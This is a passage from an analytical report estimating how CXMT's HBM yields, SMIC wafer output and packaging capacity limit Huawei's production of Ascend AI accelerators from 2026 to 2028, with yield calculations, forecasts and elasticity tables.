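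The Korean firms have meanwhile moved on to newer generations of HBM. *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%, sharpening AI memory race* (Chen, 2026) reported that HBM4E, two generations newer than HBM3E by the industry's numbering, had passed a 70% "reliability yield" in internal testing by July 2026. That figure probably measures how many finished stacks survive stress tests, so it shouldn't be compared with CXMT's figures.

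### Which step the yield covers

The 20% to 30% yield could refer to memory dies, finished stacks or the whole process, and the difference matters a lot. Popa defines yield only as the share of chips from a production line that meet specifications.

HardverFokusz, summarising the same Reuters report, gives yields of 20% overall, 30% at the front end, where CXMT makes the memory dies, and 70% at the back end, where they are stacked. These figures are consistent if the two stages' yields multiply, since 30% × 70% is 21%, though the article is unclear about how they combine and describes the 70% as a further increase. A stacking yield of 70% would mean that about 95.6% of layers are added successfully, close to the 95% in the example above.

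The banks' estimates could fit the same pattern. If Morgan Stanley's 40% is a memory yield, a stacking yield of 66% would reduce it to 27%, close to Nomura's 25%. The banks may also just have had different information. Still, CXMT's overall HBM yield was most likely between 20% and 25% in late 2026, and the company was probably losing more memory in printing the dies than in stacking them.

The size of the dies may explain much of that. Suppose an HBM die measures 120 square millimetres and 30% of them work. By the formula used earlier for processors, that implies one defect per square centimetre. An ordinary memory die a third of the size would then have a yield of 67%. (The formula is rougher for memory, because manufacturers build in spare rows of cells to replace faulty ones, and an HBM die can also fail because it is too slow or draws too much power.)

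### From wafers to accelerators

The usual forecast of CXMT's HBM capacity comes from SemiAnalysis. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) derived the forecast's starting point from CXMT's IPO filings and assumed that the government would push the company to make more HBM.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
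| CXMT's total wafers per month | 265,000 | 350,000 | 420,000 | 500,000 |
| Wafers per month for HBM | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| HBM share | 2% | 9% | 13% | 20% |

A higher estimate, from Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), is that CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its output, to HBM3, with mass production due at the end of 2026. Wang and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight because they checked it against company filings, which show that ordinary memory brought in about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025.

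Epoch AI uses the SemiAnalysis path but makes two adjustments. It treats each figure as the rate CXMT reaches at the end of the year, and it applies the five-month lag from wafer to finished accelerator. Accelerators finished in 2027 therefore contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2026 and July 2027, when the lines were smaller. If capacity rises in a straight line between the year-end figures, and CXMT was starting about 4,000 HBM wafers a month in late 2025, the totals are:

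- for chips finished in 2026, about 106,000 wafers
- for chips finished in 2027, about 385,000
- for chips finished in 2028, about 726,000

Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 would give 360,000 wafers for 2026, more than three times as many. Epoch AI says its adjustments cut that year's output by a factor of four, so it probably assumes that production grows more slowly at first than it would in a straight-line increase.

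To turn wafers into accelerators, we need the number of memory dies on a wafer, and CXMT's specifications are unknown, as Tom's Hardware notes. The 120 square millimetres assumed above is about 11 millimetres on each side, which is roughly the footprint of a foreign HBM stack. By the same geometry as for processors, a wafer has room for

70,686 ÷ 120 − 942 ÷ √240 ≈ 528 dies.

The example uses the 96 GB version of the 950DT, which has four stacks of eight memory dies, or 32 dies in all. It uses a packaging yield of 80%, as in Epoch AI's other estimates.

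| | 25% overall HBM yield | 70% overall HBM yield |
|---|---|---|
| Memory dies per wafer | 528 | 528 |
| Dies that end up in working stacks | 132 | 370 |
| Working 8-high stacks per wafer | 16.5 | 46.2 |
| Finished 950DTs per wafer | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| 950DTs a year from 30,000 wafers a month | 1.2 million | 3.3 million |

These numbers are too high if CXMT's dies are larger than foreign ones, which is plausible on an older process. At 150 square millimetres per die, a wafer holds 417 dies, and every figure below the first row falls by about a fifth. If the 25% covers only the memory yield, and a 66% stacking yield must still be applied, the 1.2 million falls to about 790,000.

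The 144 GB version of the chip needs 12-high stacks and uses 48 memory dies, compared with 32 for the 96 GB version. The same supply of dies is therefore enough for a third fewer chips, even before counting the extra stacking losses. Epoch AI assumes Huawei will ship the 96 GB version first because CXMT is more likely to manage 8-high stacks.

The same arithmetic, applied to all the wafers used for 2027's chips, gives about 1.3 million 950DTs at a 25% yield and 3.6 million at 70%. That assumes all the memory goes to Huawei, but Epoch AI projects that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete for more. Huawei has also said the Ascend 960 will have twice the memory capacity of the 950, so the same supply of HBM would be enough for half as many chips.

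Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 is consistent with this calculation. Those chips need 1.2 million stacks, including those lost in packaging. Given Huawei's share of the supply and a small contribution from XMC, CXMT would need to make about 1.4 million stacks from its 106,000 wafers, which implies an overall yield of 20%.

The timing is a bigger problem for that forecast. With a five-month lag between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator, memory for a chip finished by December has to be started by the end of July. HardverFokusz dates CXMT's trial production of HBM3E to August, and Morgan Stanley dates mass production to November. Accelerators using wafers started in November would be finished in April 2027. Most of those 240,000 chips would therefore probably be finished in 2027, unless Huawei had a useful amount of CXMT's earlier HBM3 or another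 supplier. Without all 240,000, Epoch AI's total for Huawei in 2026 falls from 1.5 million to about 1.26 million.

Forecasts for 2030 are much rougher. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could have ten times as much HBM capacity at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, because analysts expect it to triple its total capacity, to about 1.05 million wafers a month, and the HBM share could pass 30%. Wang and colleagues expect total capacity of 500,000 at the end of 2028, so CXMT would have to add 275,000 a year in 2029 and 2030, more than three times the 80,000 they expect it to add in 2028. If it kept adding 80,000 a year and gave 32% of the total to HBM, it would have about 210,000 HBM wafers a month, a sevenfold increase. Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario is much higher, at 600,000 HBM wafers a month across all Chinese makers.

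### XMC and the other entrants

XMC, a contract chipmaker in Wuhan, is the second source in most forecasts. Its parent, YMTC, is China's leading maker of flash memory and has years of experience with hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly, without solder. Around 2024 XMC started a project to package HBM this way and bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. As of January 2026 it was still developing its TSV process.

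Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. A tenth of CXMT's 30,000 wafers matches XMC's planned capacity. But Tom's Hardware notes that XMC needs special DRAM dies from another company, which may have to be CXMT. In that case, XMC's stacks would use some of the wafers Epoch AI has already counted for CXMT. Leaving XMC out of the estimate lowers Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM by about 12%, from enough for 240,000 chips to 212,000.

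YMTC could eventually solve this problem by making DRAM itself. Borecraft reports that YMTC plans to use roughly half of a new plant for DRAM, has sent out LPDDR samples and is working on HBM with TSVs. JCET, the packaging company, has shown a design for packaging HBM3E at 960 gigabytes a second per stack, but Wccftech notes that JCET lacks the manufacturing for it. Epoch AI also expects the smaller memory makers JHICC and Swaysure to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

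For now these are plans and samples. On 25 November, Downing wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

### Huawei's own-brand memory

Downing also noted that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Huawei announced two types in September 2025, both for the Ascend 950. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0, a cheap memory that Huawei calls HBM but that is probably close to LPDDR. The 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0, which is faster.

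The names identify the designer, but the dies could come from several places. Zuhair's *Huawei To Establish HBM Production Lines By 2026* described an earlier plan for Huawei to work with XMC and reach production by 2026. CXMT is the other obvious candidate, since it has the only large Chinese-owned DRAM lines and sent Huawei its HBM3 samples. Tom's Hardware found those samples surprising because the 950 was supposed to use Huawei's proprietary memory instead of standard HBM3. HiZQ may be CXMT memory built to Huawei's design, or some of it may be foreign memory with a Huawei label.

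The next chip makes the second explanation more plausible. In September 2026 Huawei brought the launch of the Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). With a five-month lag, production of the memory for chips finished in March had to start by October, when CXMT was still in trial production. Consistent with this, Huawei has reportedly told customers that the 960DT will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory.

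Huawei is designing custom HBM and is due to present a paper on it in February 2027 at ISSCC, the main conference on chip circuits. すまほん!! reports that the design has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as the HBM4 standard, and builds the stack by bonding five whole wafers before cutting them up.

Bonding whole wafers is quicker than placing dies one at a time, but the maker can't leave out bad dies. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, and the bad ones are randomly placed, all five layers are good in 59% of stacks. If only 30% work, as HardverFokusz's breakdown implies for CXMT, about one stack in 400 is good. Huawei could improve on that with smaller dies or enough spare circuits to repair most faults. Even so, the design needs much better memory wafers than CXMT seems to be making for HBM3E, so it is unlikely to add much supply soon.

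### Which tools China can still buy

Export controls restrict the early steps of HBM production much more than the later ones. Epoch AI compiled the list below for stacked processors, but HBM uses most of the same steps.

| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching TSVs | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Lining and filling TSVs | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
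| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Temporary bonding to a carrier | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Wafer-to-wafer bonding | EV Group | No |
| Die-to-wafer hybrid bonding | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Measuring alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The 2022 limit on tools for making memory with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less also affects the dies. It would cover CXMT's HBM3 process if the actual half-pitch is close to the 16 nanometres in the process's name. CXMT therefore faces the tightest controls in printing the dies and making the TSVs, and it appears to lose the most memory in the dies.

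Chinese firms are buying large quantities of the tools that export controls don't cover. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of die-to-wafer hybrid bonders, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. Not all of these sales are for HBM, since Huawei also wants to stack processors.

Domestic toolmakers are trying to fill the gaps. Naura, which has about 30% of China's market for etching tools, now sells etching, deposition and cleaning equipment for HBM, and Maxwell has developed a hybrid bonder. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether memory makers had approved any of this equipment for mass production. It expects yields to improve more slowly with new domestic equipment, especially if the factories lack good inspection tools.

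Even with access to tools, China may not have the stacking capacity ready on time. CXMT is spending 17.1 billion yuan on an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, and 장 reports that its opening has been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year. Any delay could leave finished memory dies waiting to be stacked.

### HBM or ordinary memory

CXMT has plenty of wafers. SemiAnalysis expects it to use 30,000 a month for HBM at the end of 2026, less than a tenth of its total, and it could in principle convert more lines. But the worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM very profitable. CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.3 billion, about eight times what it was a year earlier, with an operating margin of around 70%. Its prices rose 57% from the previous quarter, while its memory shipments rose only 11%. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary DRAM now earns a higher margin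 than HBM.

CXMT gives up an estimated $9,000 in revenue for each wafer it moves to HBM, based on its revenue that quarter and its capacity of roughly 800,000 wafers. At a 25% overall yield, a wafer of HBM contains 16.5 working stacks, and each would have to sell for about $550 to match that revenue. At a 70% yield, the price could be as low as $200. These are minimum prices because they leave out the cost of the TSVs, the stacking and the extra tests.

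The matching price has probably risen since. Wang and colleagues think CXMT's revenue could exceed $50 billion for 2026, including a little over $16 billion in the first half. That would put second-half revenue at about $34 billion, or $17,000 a wafer. At a 25% yield, an HBM stack would have to sell for about $1,000 to match that.

| Price of a 24 GB stack | HBM revenue per wafer at 25% yield | At 70% yield |
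|---|---|---|
| $360, at the $15 a gigabyte Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM | about $6,000 | about $17,000 |
| $1,000 | about $17,000 | about $46,000 |
| $4,000, a Shenzhen broker's price for HBM3E in late 2026 | about $66,000 | about $185,000 |

At the lowest of these prices, CXMT would earn much less revenue from HBM at its current yield than from ordinary memory. At the broker's price, it would earn several times as much from HBM as from ordinary memory, even after throwing away three-quarters of the dies. The price Chinese chip designers will pay CXMT is not public. It is probably between the two, since CXMT's HBM is slower than the smuggled Korean memory.

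The incentive to make ordinary memory instead of HBM should last for a while. Wang and colleagues expect a global DRAM shortage of a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and more than 10% in 2027, possibly continuing through 2028. They still forecast that HBM will take a growing share of CXMT's expansion: 25,000 of the 85,000 wafers a month it adds in 2026, 25,000 of 70,000 in 2027 and 45,000 of 80,000 in 2028. They assume the government will press CXMT to make HBM, so if that pressure is weaker, CXMT could fall well short of 100,000 HBM wafers a month.

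The government can apply it as a shareholder in CXMT. State investment vehicles held more than 30% of the company when it applied to list its shares, and the largest shareholder belongs to the city of Hefei. Hefei kept funding CXMT while it accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan over nearly a decade, so its owners have shown they will accept poor returns for a long time.

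## Can designers get by with less HBM and smaller dies?

Huawei can build accelerators without HBM, and such chips make up half of the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026. They are good at only part of the work of running an AI model, and Huawei intends a different chip for training. Smaller processor dies have been a clearer success, because SMIC should get about twice as much computing power from each wafer. In the longer term, Huawei plans to link thousands of weak chips and to stack processor dies on top of each other. Both could give customers faster machines, but neither makes China's supply of working dies go further.

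### Three Ascends compared

Xu (2025) announced in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the 950PR and 950DT would use the same processor die with different memory. The table combines Huawei's figures, some from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, with Epoch AI's die areas and its interpretation of the memory.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 2 of about 665 mm² | 2 of about 400 mm² | 2 of about 400 mm² |
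| Memory type | HBM2E | HiBL 1.0, probably close to LPDDR | HiZQ 2.0, a type of HBM |
| HBM stacks | 8 | probably none | 4 |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 128 GB | 96 or 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Peak operations per second | about 780 trillion (16-bit) | 1,000 trillion (8-bit), 2,000 trillion (4-bit) | 1,000 trillion (8-bit), 2,000 trillion (4-bit) |

The 950 gets part of its speed from working with shorter numbers. This also saves memory and bandwidth, since a 4-bit number needs half as much of both as an 8-bit one. Shorter numbers are less precise, although Xu said that Huawei's own 8-bit format comes close to 16-bit quality.

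### An accelerator without HBM

A language model first reads the whole input at once, in a stage called prefill. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in a stage called decode. In both stages, the processor has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. The processor can use each weight it fetches for thousands of input tokens during prefill, but for only one token per user during decode.

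The 950PR can perform 625 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Applying a one-byte (8-bit) weight to a token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip has to work on about 313 tokens at once to keep its processor busy, while the 950DT needs 125. A prompt of a few thousand tokens is enough for either chip. In decode, though, the 950PR would need to serve about 313 users at once, and it would also have to fetch each user's stored context for every new token. In practice, its processor would be idle much of the time, and the chip would generate text at about 40% of the 950DT's speed.

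Huawei calls the 950PR's memory "low-cost HBM", and Xu presented it as a way for customers to spend less on work that needs little bandwidth. Epoch AI suggests it is really something close to LPDDR. The best evidence is a picture that, if genuine, shows the chip's memory modules too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The chip also has only half the 910C's bandwidth, and it went into mass production when CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR and very little HBM. Epoch AI acknowledges that CXMT may have made a custom memory instead.

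Chips like this can also be useful to companies that can get HBM. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses graphics memory and matches the 950PR's 4-bit speed and bandwidth. Epoch AI suspects that American AI companies use it for prefill.

The saving in memory production is large. If a wafer of ordinary memory gives 1,000 working 2 GB dies, which is a rough guess, it would supply about fifteen 950PRs. A wafer of CXMT's HBM at a 25% yield supplies about four 950DTs. Both figures are before packaging losses. The 750,000 950PRs planned for 2026 would need 4,000 wafers a month, around 1% of CXMT's expected year-end capacity.

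However, a customer who buys 950PRs for prefill still needs other chips for decode. Suppose a service needs one decode chip for every prefill chip (an invented ratio). If Huawei can supply 300,000 chips with HBM, it can usefully sell the same number of 950PRs. Any additional 950PRs would have to run decode slowly. Xu expects AI agents to work with ever longer inputs, which would increase prefill's share of the work and make the 950PR more useful.

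Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's memory specifications through 2029 that the company plans more accelerators without HBM. But AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that a 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027, two quarters after the 960DT. If "PR" means the same as it does for the 950, Huawei intends to keep offering a version with cheaper memory.

### Fewer and shorter HBM stacks

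The 950DT uses four HBM stacks, compared with eight in the 910C. It still has more bandwidth because each stack is supposed to deliver about 1,000 gigabytes a second instead of 400. Huawei therefore needs fewer stacks per accelerator, but the newer memory is harder to make.

In his speech, Xu mentioned only a 144 GB version. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's documentation also lists a 96 GB version with the same 4 TB/s of bandwidth. Epoch AI concludes that this version has 8-high stacks instead of 12-high ones. It is unlikely to be a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack switched off, since that would leave 108 GB and 3 TB/s.

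Shorter stacks save more memory dies than the difference in capacity suggests. If each layer is added successfully 95% of the time, the 96 GB version uses 48 good memory dies on average, including those lost in failed stacks, while the 144 GB version uses 89. But the 96 GB version has less room for users' data. If a model's weights fill 60 GB on each chip, it has 36 GB left for stored context, compared with 84 GB on the larger version, so it can handle fewer than half as many conversations of the same length.

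Nvidia may make a similar compromise. Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB of memory for its Rubin Ultra, down from the 1 TB it originally planned.

Even with shorter stacks, the 950DT has been slow to arrive. In June, a Huawei executive said the company would deploy it on Huawei Cloud in August, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster built with the chip began operating in mid-November. It cost about $150 million, which would buy at most 7,500 chips at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes. A summary of brokerage research, 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), forecasts volume supply around the turn of the year and attributes the timing to limited capacity rather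 than weak demand.

### What smaller dies save

At the defect rate assumed earlier, a SMIC wafer gives about 50 working dies of the 950's size or 14 of the 910C's. In computing power, that is 12.6 H100-equivalents per wafer for the 950 and 5.5 for the 910C. If the newer N+3 process has more defects and only 23% of the 950's dies work, each wafer still provides about 8.3 H100-equivalents.

But each finished chip is weaker. It takes 56% more 950s than 910Cs to reach the same number of H100-equivalents, and correspondingly more packages, servers and network links. Huawei also used some of the smaller die's area for circuits that make the chip easier to program.

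This saving may not last. Huawei has promised that the Ascend 960 will double the 950's computing power, but Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both on N+3. Without a higher clock speed or a more efficient design, the 960 would need about 1,600 mm² of processor silicon, or four dies of the 950's size. The Ascend 970 is supposed to double performance again, but its process is only about 20% denser, so by the same reasoning it would need 3.3 times as much silicon as the 950.

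Moving some circuits into the memory could free up space on the processor. The custom HBM that Huawei will present in February 2027 has built-in memory controllers, and Nvidia claims that a similar change leaves 25% more room for computing on its processor dies. But *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) says it isn't clear whether Huawei's design is related to the memory planned for Ascend.

### Packaging

The thousands of wires between the HBM and the processor are too fine and closely packed for an ordinary circuit board, so they run through the interposer. The interposer also lets a designer combine several dies in one package, so Huawei can build a large processor out of small dies that are easier to make.

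One bad joint can waste the whole package, because heating it to recover the HBM damages many of the stacks. Fewer parts mean fewer chances of failure. The 910C has ten (two processor dies and eight stacks), and Epoch AI's assumed 80% packaging yield would require each to attach successfully 97.8% of the time. With the same success rate, the six parts of a 950DT would give a yield of 87%. A 960 with four processor dies and eight stacks would have 12 parts and a yield of 77%, and each failure would waste about twice as much silicon and memory. (The example leaves out other problems, such as large interposers warping.)

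China has more experience in packaging than in most other parts of the chip supply chain. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. Wang's *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner* reports that SJ Semiconductor, a newer firm specialising in advanced packaging, has completed a third plant in Jiangyin. The firm was China's fourth-largest packaging and testing company in 2024, according to Gartner figures in The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026).

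SJ Semiconductor also has plenty of money. It raised about 5 billion yuan when it listed its shares in April, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project* reports that the company has started building a 10 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for AI and data-centre chips. We can't infer much from investment about how many large packages a plant can make or how many will work, so the 80% yield is still an assumption.

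### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD holds up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips. The SuperPoD can run models too large for a few Ascends, but it uses a huge number of chips.

Xu claimed that the SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's forthcoming NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. Nvidia was counting dies when it chose the number 144, and has since renamed the system NVL72 because it contains 72 finished chips. Counted in finished chips, the SuperPoD would need 114 times as many for 6.7 times the computing power, so one Nvidia chip matches about 17 of the SuperPoD's 950DTs on paper.

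At the yields used earlier, filling one SuperPoD takes about 410 SMIC wafers and, with a 25% HBM yield, about 2,500 CXMT wafers. The 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast would fill 39 SuperPoDs. DeepSeek alone plans to deploy at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei says its largest clusters can support a million processors, which is two-thirds of the Ascends Epoch AI expects it to make this year.

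Customers can't use all of that computing power equally well. In Nvidia's 72-chip system, every chip can communicate with the others at full speed at the same time. Huawei achieved this in its 384-chip system, but not in its 8,192-chip SuperPoD. The SuperPoD has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in total, so data going to a distant chip passes through shared links that can become congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published how fast one half of the system can send data to the other, which makes the system's performance hard to judge.

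A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer weights to hold and fetch, which helps when memory is scarce. This approach works well only if the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips.

Systems with more chips are also harder to keep reliable. If each chip failed once in five years (a rate chosen for illustration), a 72-chip system would have a failure about every 25 days and a full SuperPoD about every five hours. Xu said Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable, but the system also needs more switches and power.

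### Stacking processors with LogicFolding

Huawei's LogicFolding splits a processor across two layers of silicon and joins them face to face through tiny copper pads. Signals that used to cross the die can go straight up or down instead. Huawei (2026) announced the technique in May and expects it to give its best chips the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The first chip to use it will be this autumn's Kirin phone processor.

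*Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (Tingbo He, 2026) gives Huawei's measurements of that chip. Transistor density rose from about 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre compared with the previous Kirin, and the AI section did the same work with 66% less power. Part of that saving came from shorter wires, and part came from replacing the AI section's one large and two small cores with four large ones, which could run more slowly and at a lower voltage.

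The density figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. If the layers are the same size, the chip has 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon that SMIC processes, 23% fewer than the flat chip it replaced. LogicFolding can make a chip faster without EUV, but it takes more wafers.

Both layers also have to work. Stacking two untested dies is about as risky as printing one die with twice the area, even if the bonding never fails. With 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the yields are:

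| Size of each die | One die works | Both dies work |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone processor) | 70% | 49% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 12% |
| 800 mm² | 12% | about 1.5% |

Two wafers of ordinary 950 dies would give about 100 working dies, enough for 50 two-die chips. If the same two wafers were bonded together, they would give only about 18 working stacks. For half the stacks to work, SMIC would have to cut its defects by two-thirds, or Huawei would have to sell stacks with their faulty sections switched off.

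Testing the dies first and stacking only good ones would avoid most of this loss. But placing dies one at a time is accurate only to about a micrometre, according to Tingbo He, and the copper pads in the new Kirin are 1.5 micrometres apart. Huawei prefers to bond whole wafers, as in its custom HBM, because wafers line up more precisely.

Heat will be a bigger problem in data centres than in phones, because a phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds. Even in the Kirin, Huawei folded only selected circuits, and at full speed the main blocks produced more heat per square millimetre than they did in the flat chip. Huawei is also working on supplying power to larger stacks, and one of its papers for the February conference describes a stacked voltage regulator for AI processors that need more than a thousand amps, according to IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术*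 (2026).

The 990 should be the first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding, around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Caixin Global (2026) gives 2030 or 2031 and notes that the method resembles one TSMC has used in mass production since 2022. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* also finds little new in the method. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked processors made on a much denser process in 2028.

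Until then, LogicFolding could slightly reduce the number of Ascends SMIC can make, because folded phone chips need more wafers. If a phone processor with as many transistors as the 137 mm² one were folded with the density gain Huawei reports, each layer would measure about 88 mm². SMIC would then get about 230 working processors per wafer instead of 321. Supplying 40 million phones a year would take an extra 4,000 wafers a month, more than a third of the number needed for the Ascend production Epoch AI forecasts.

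## Which shortage limits output, and when does that change?

Huawei is short of HBM for its best accelerators and will probably remain so through 2027. Some smaller Chinese designers seem unable to get enough wafers from SMIC, regardless of how much memory they have. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to expand HBM production much faster than SMIC adds advanced capacity, so Huawei could also be short of processor dies by 2028.

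### Combining the inputs

The scarcest part sets how many accelerators Huawei can finish:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good processor dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging slots

A packaging slot is the capacity to assemble one package, whether or not the package works. The table applies the formula to the 96 GB Ascend 950DT, which has two processor dies and four HBM stacks. It covers chips that Huawei would finish in 2027 using CXMT's memory.

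| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC wafers per month for this chip | 3,000 | 7,000 | 15,000 |
| Processor yield | 23% | 35% | 52% |
| **Processor dies are enough for** | 590,000 | 2.1 million | 6.7 million |
| CXMT's HBM wafers for Huawei, full year | 135,000 | 270,000 | 270,000 |
| Overall HBM yield | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| **HBM is enough for** | 440,000 | 1.1 million | 2.2 million |
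| **Packaging slots** | 900,000 | 1.9 million | 3 million |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| **Finished chips** | 310,000 | 890,000 | 2 million |
| What limits output | HBM | HBM | HBM |

The SMIC wafer numbers are guesses. Huawei would need about 11,000 wafers a month for all the Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast, and some of those wafers would go to the 950PR. The low case is close to an earlier J.P. Morgan estimate, reported by Tom's Hardware, that Huawei would get 600,000 to 650,000 dies, counted as if each measured 700 square millimetres. By area, that is about 1.1 million dies of the 950's size, enough for 550,000 chips.

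For memory, the middle case uses SemiAnalysis's wafer forecast and assumes Huawei gets 70% of the output. It also assumes a 25% yield, which matches Wang and colleagues' model, where a 35% memory yield is multiplied by a 70% stacking yield for 8-high HBM3. The low case halves the number of wafers. The high case doubles the yield, which is optimistic because CXMT would have to start many of these wafers before the spring of 2027.

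Nobody publishes the number of packaging slots. The low figure is roughly what Huawei would need for the 750,000 HBM chips in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast, the middle figure would cover all 1.5 million Ascends, and the high figure is a guess.

HBM limits output in all three cases, but in each one SMIC and CXMT do well or badly together. CXMT could improve while SMIC struggles with N+3, so the next table mixes the two companies' cases, with packaging yield at 80% and no shortage of packaging slots.

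| | Low HBM | Middle HBM | High HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low processor dies | 360,000 (HBM) | 470,000 (dies) | 470,000 (dies) |
| Middle processor dies | 360,000 (HBM) | 890,000 (HBM) | 1.7 million (dies) |
| High processor dies | 360,000 (HBM) | 890,000 (HBM) | 1.8 million (HBM) |

Dies limit output in three of the nine combinations. If SMIC provides 7,000 wafers a month at a 35% yield, dies become scarcer than memory once CXMT's overall HBM yield passes about 47%. Packaging could become the limit at a slightly lower HBM yield. With only 1.9 million packaging slots, Huawei would finish 1.5 million chips in that combination instead of 1.7 million.

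### How much each input adds

The elasticity of output with respect to HBM is the percentage change in finished chips divided by the percentage change in HBM supply. For a single product, it is 1 when HBM is the scarcest part and 0 when another part is. Packaging yield affects output whichever part is scarcest, because it determines what share of assembled chips work. Raising it from 80% to 88%, a relative gain of 10%, therefore adds 10% to output.

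These elasticities hold only for small changes. In the middle case, 10% more HBM adds 10% more chips, but doubling the HBM adds only about 70%, because the packaging slots run out at 1.9 million.

Huawei makes several products, and only some use Chinese HBM, so its total output grows by a smaller percentage than the supply of that memory. Epoch AI expects 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends made in 2026 to use Chinese HBM. If China made 10% more of it, Huawei could build another 24,000 chips, which would raise total Ascend output by 1.6%.

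| Output measured | Epoch AI's 2026 total | Effect of 10% more Chinese HBM | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | +10% | 1 |
| All 950DTs | 320,000 | +7.5% | 0.75 |
| All Ascends with HBM | 750,000 | +3.2% | 0.32 |
| All Ascends | 1.5 million | +1.6% | 0.16 |
| All Ascends, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | +1.4% | 0.14 |

The 1.6% is low because half the Ascends in the forecast don't use HBM and another third use foreign stacks, not because HBM is plentiful. Because that third relies on foreign stacks, 10% more foreign HBM would add 51,000 chips, or 3.4%, so foreign memory still affects the 2026 total more than Chinese memory does.

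That should change as the foreign stock runs out. Suppose Huawei makes the middle-case 890,000 950DTs in 2027 with Chinese HBM, another 750,000 950PRs and nothing else. The elasticity of its total output with respect to Chinese HBM would then be 0.54, more than three times as high as in 2026.

All of this assumes that Huawei has enough processor dies for the extra memory. The 950PR and 950DT use the same die, so if dies are scarce, SMIC's output limits how many 950s Huawei can make, and HBM only determines how many of them are 950DTs. More HBM would let Huawei build 24,000 of the planned 950PRs as 950DTs instead. The number of chips and their H100-equivalents wouldn't change, but each of those 24,000 chips would have two and a half times the memory bandwidth.

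### The case for HBM and the case for SMIC

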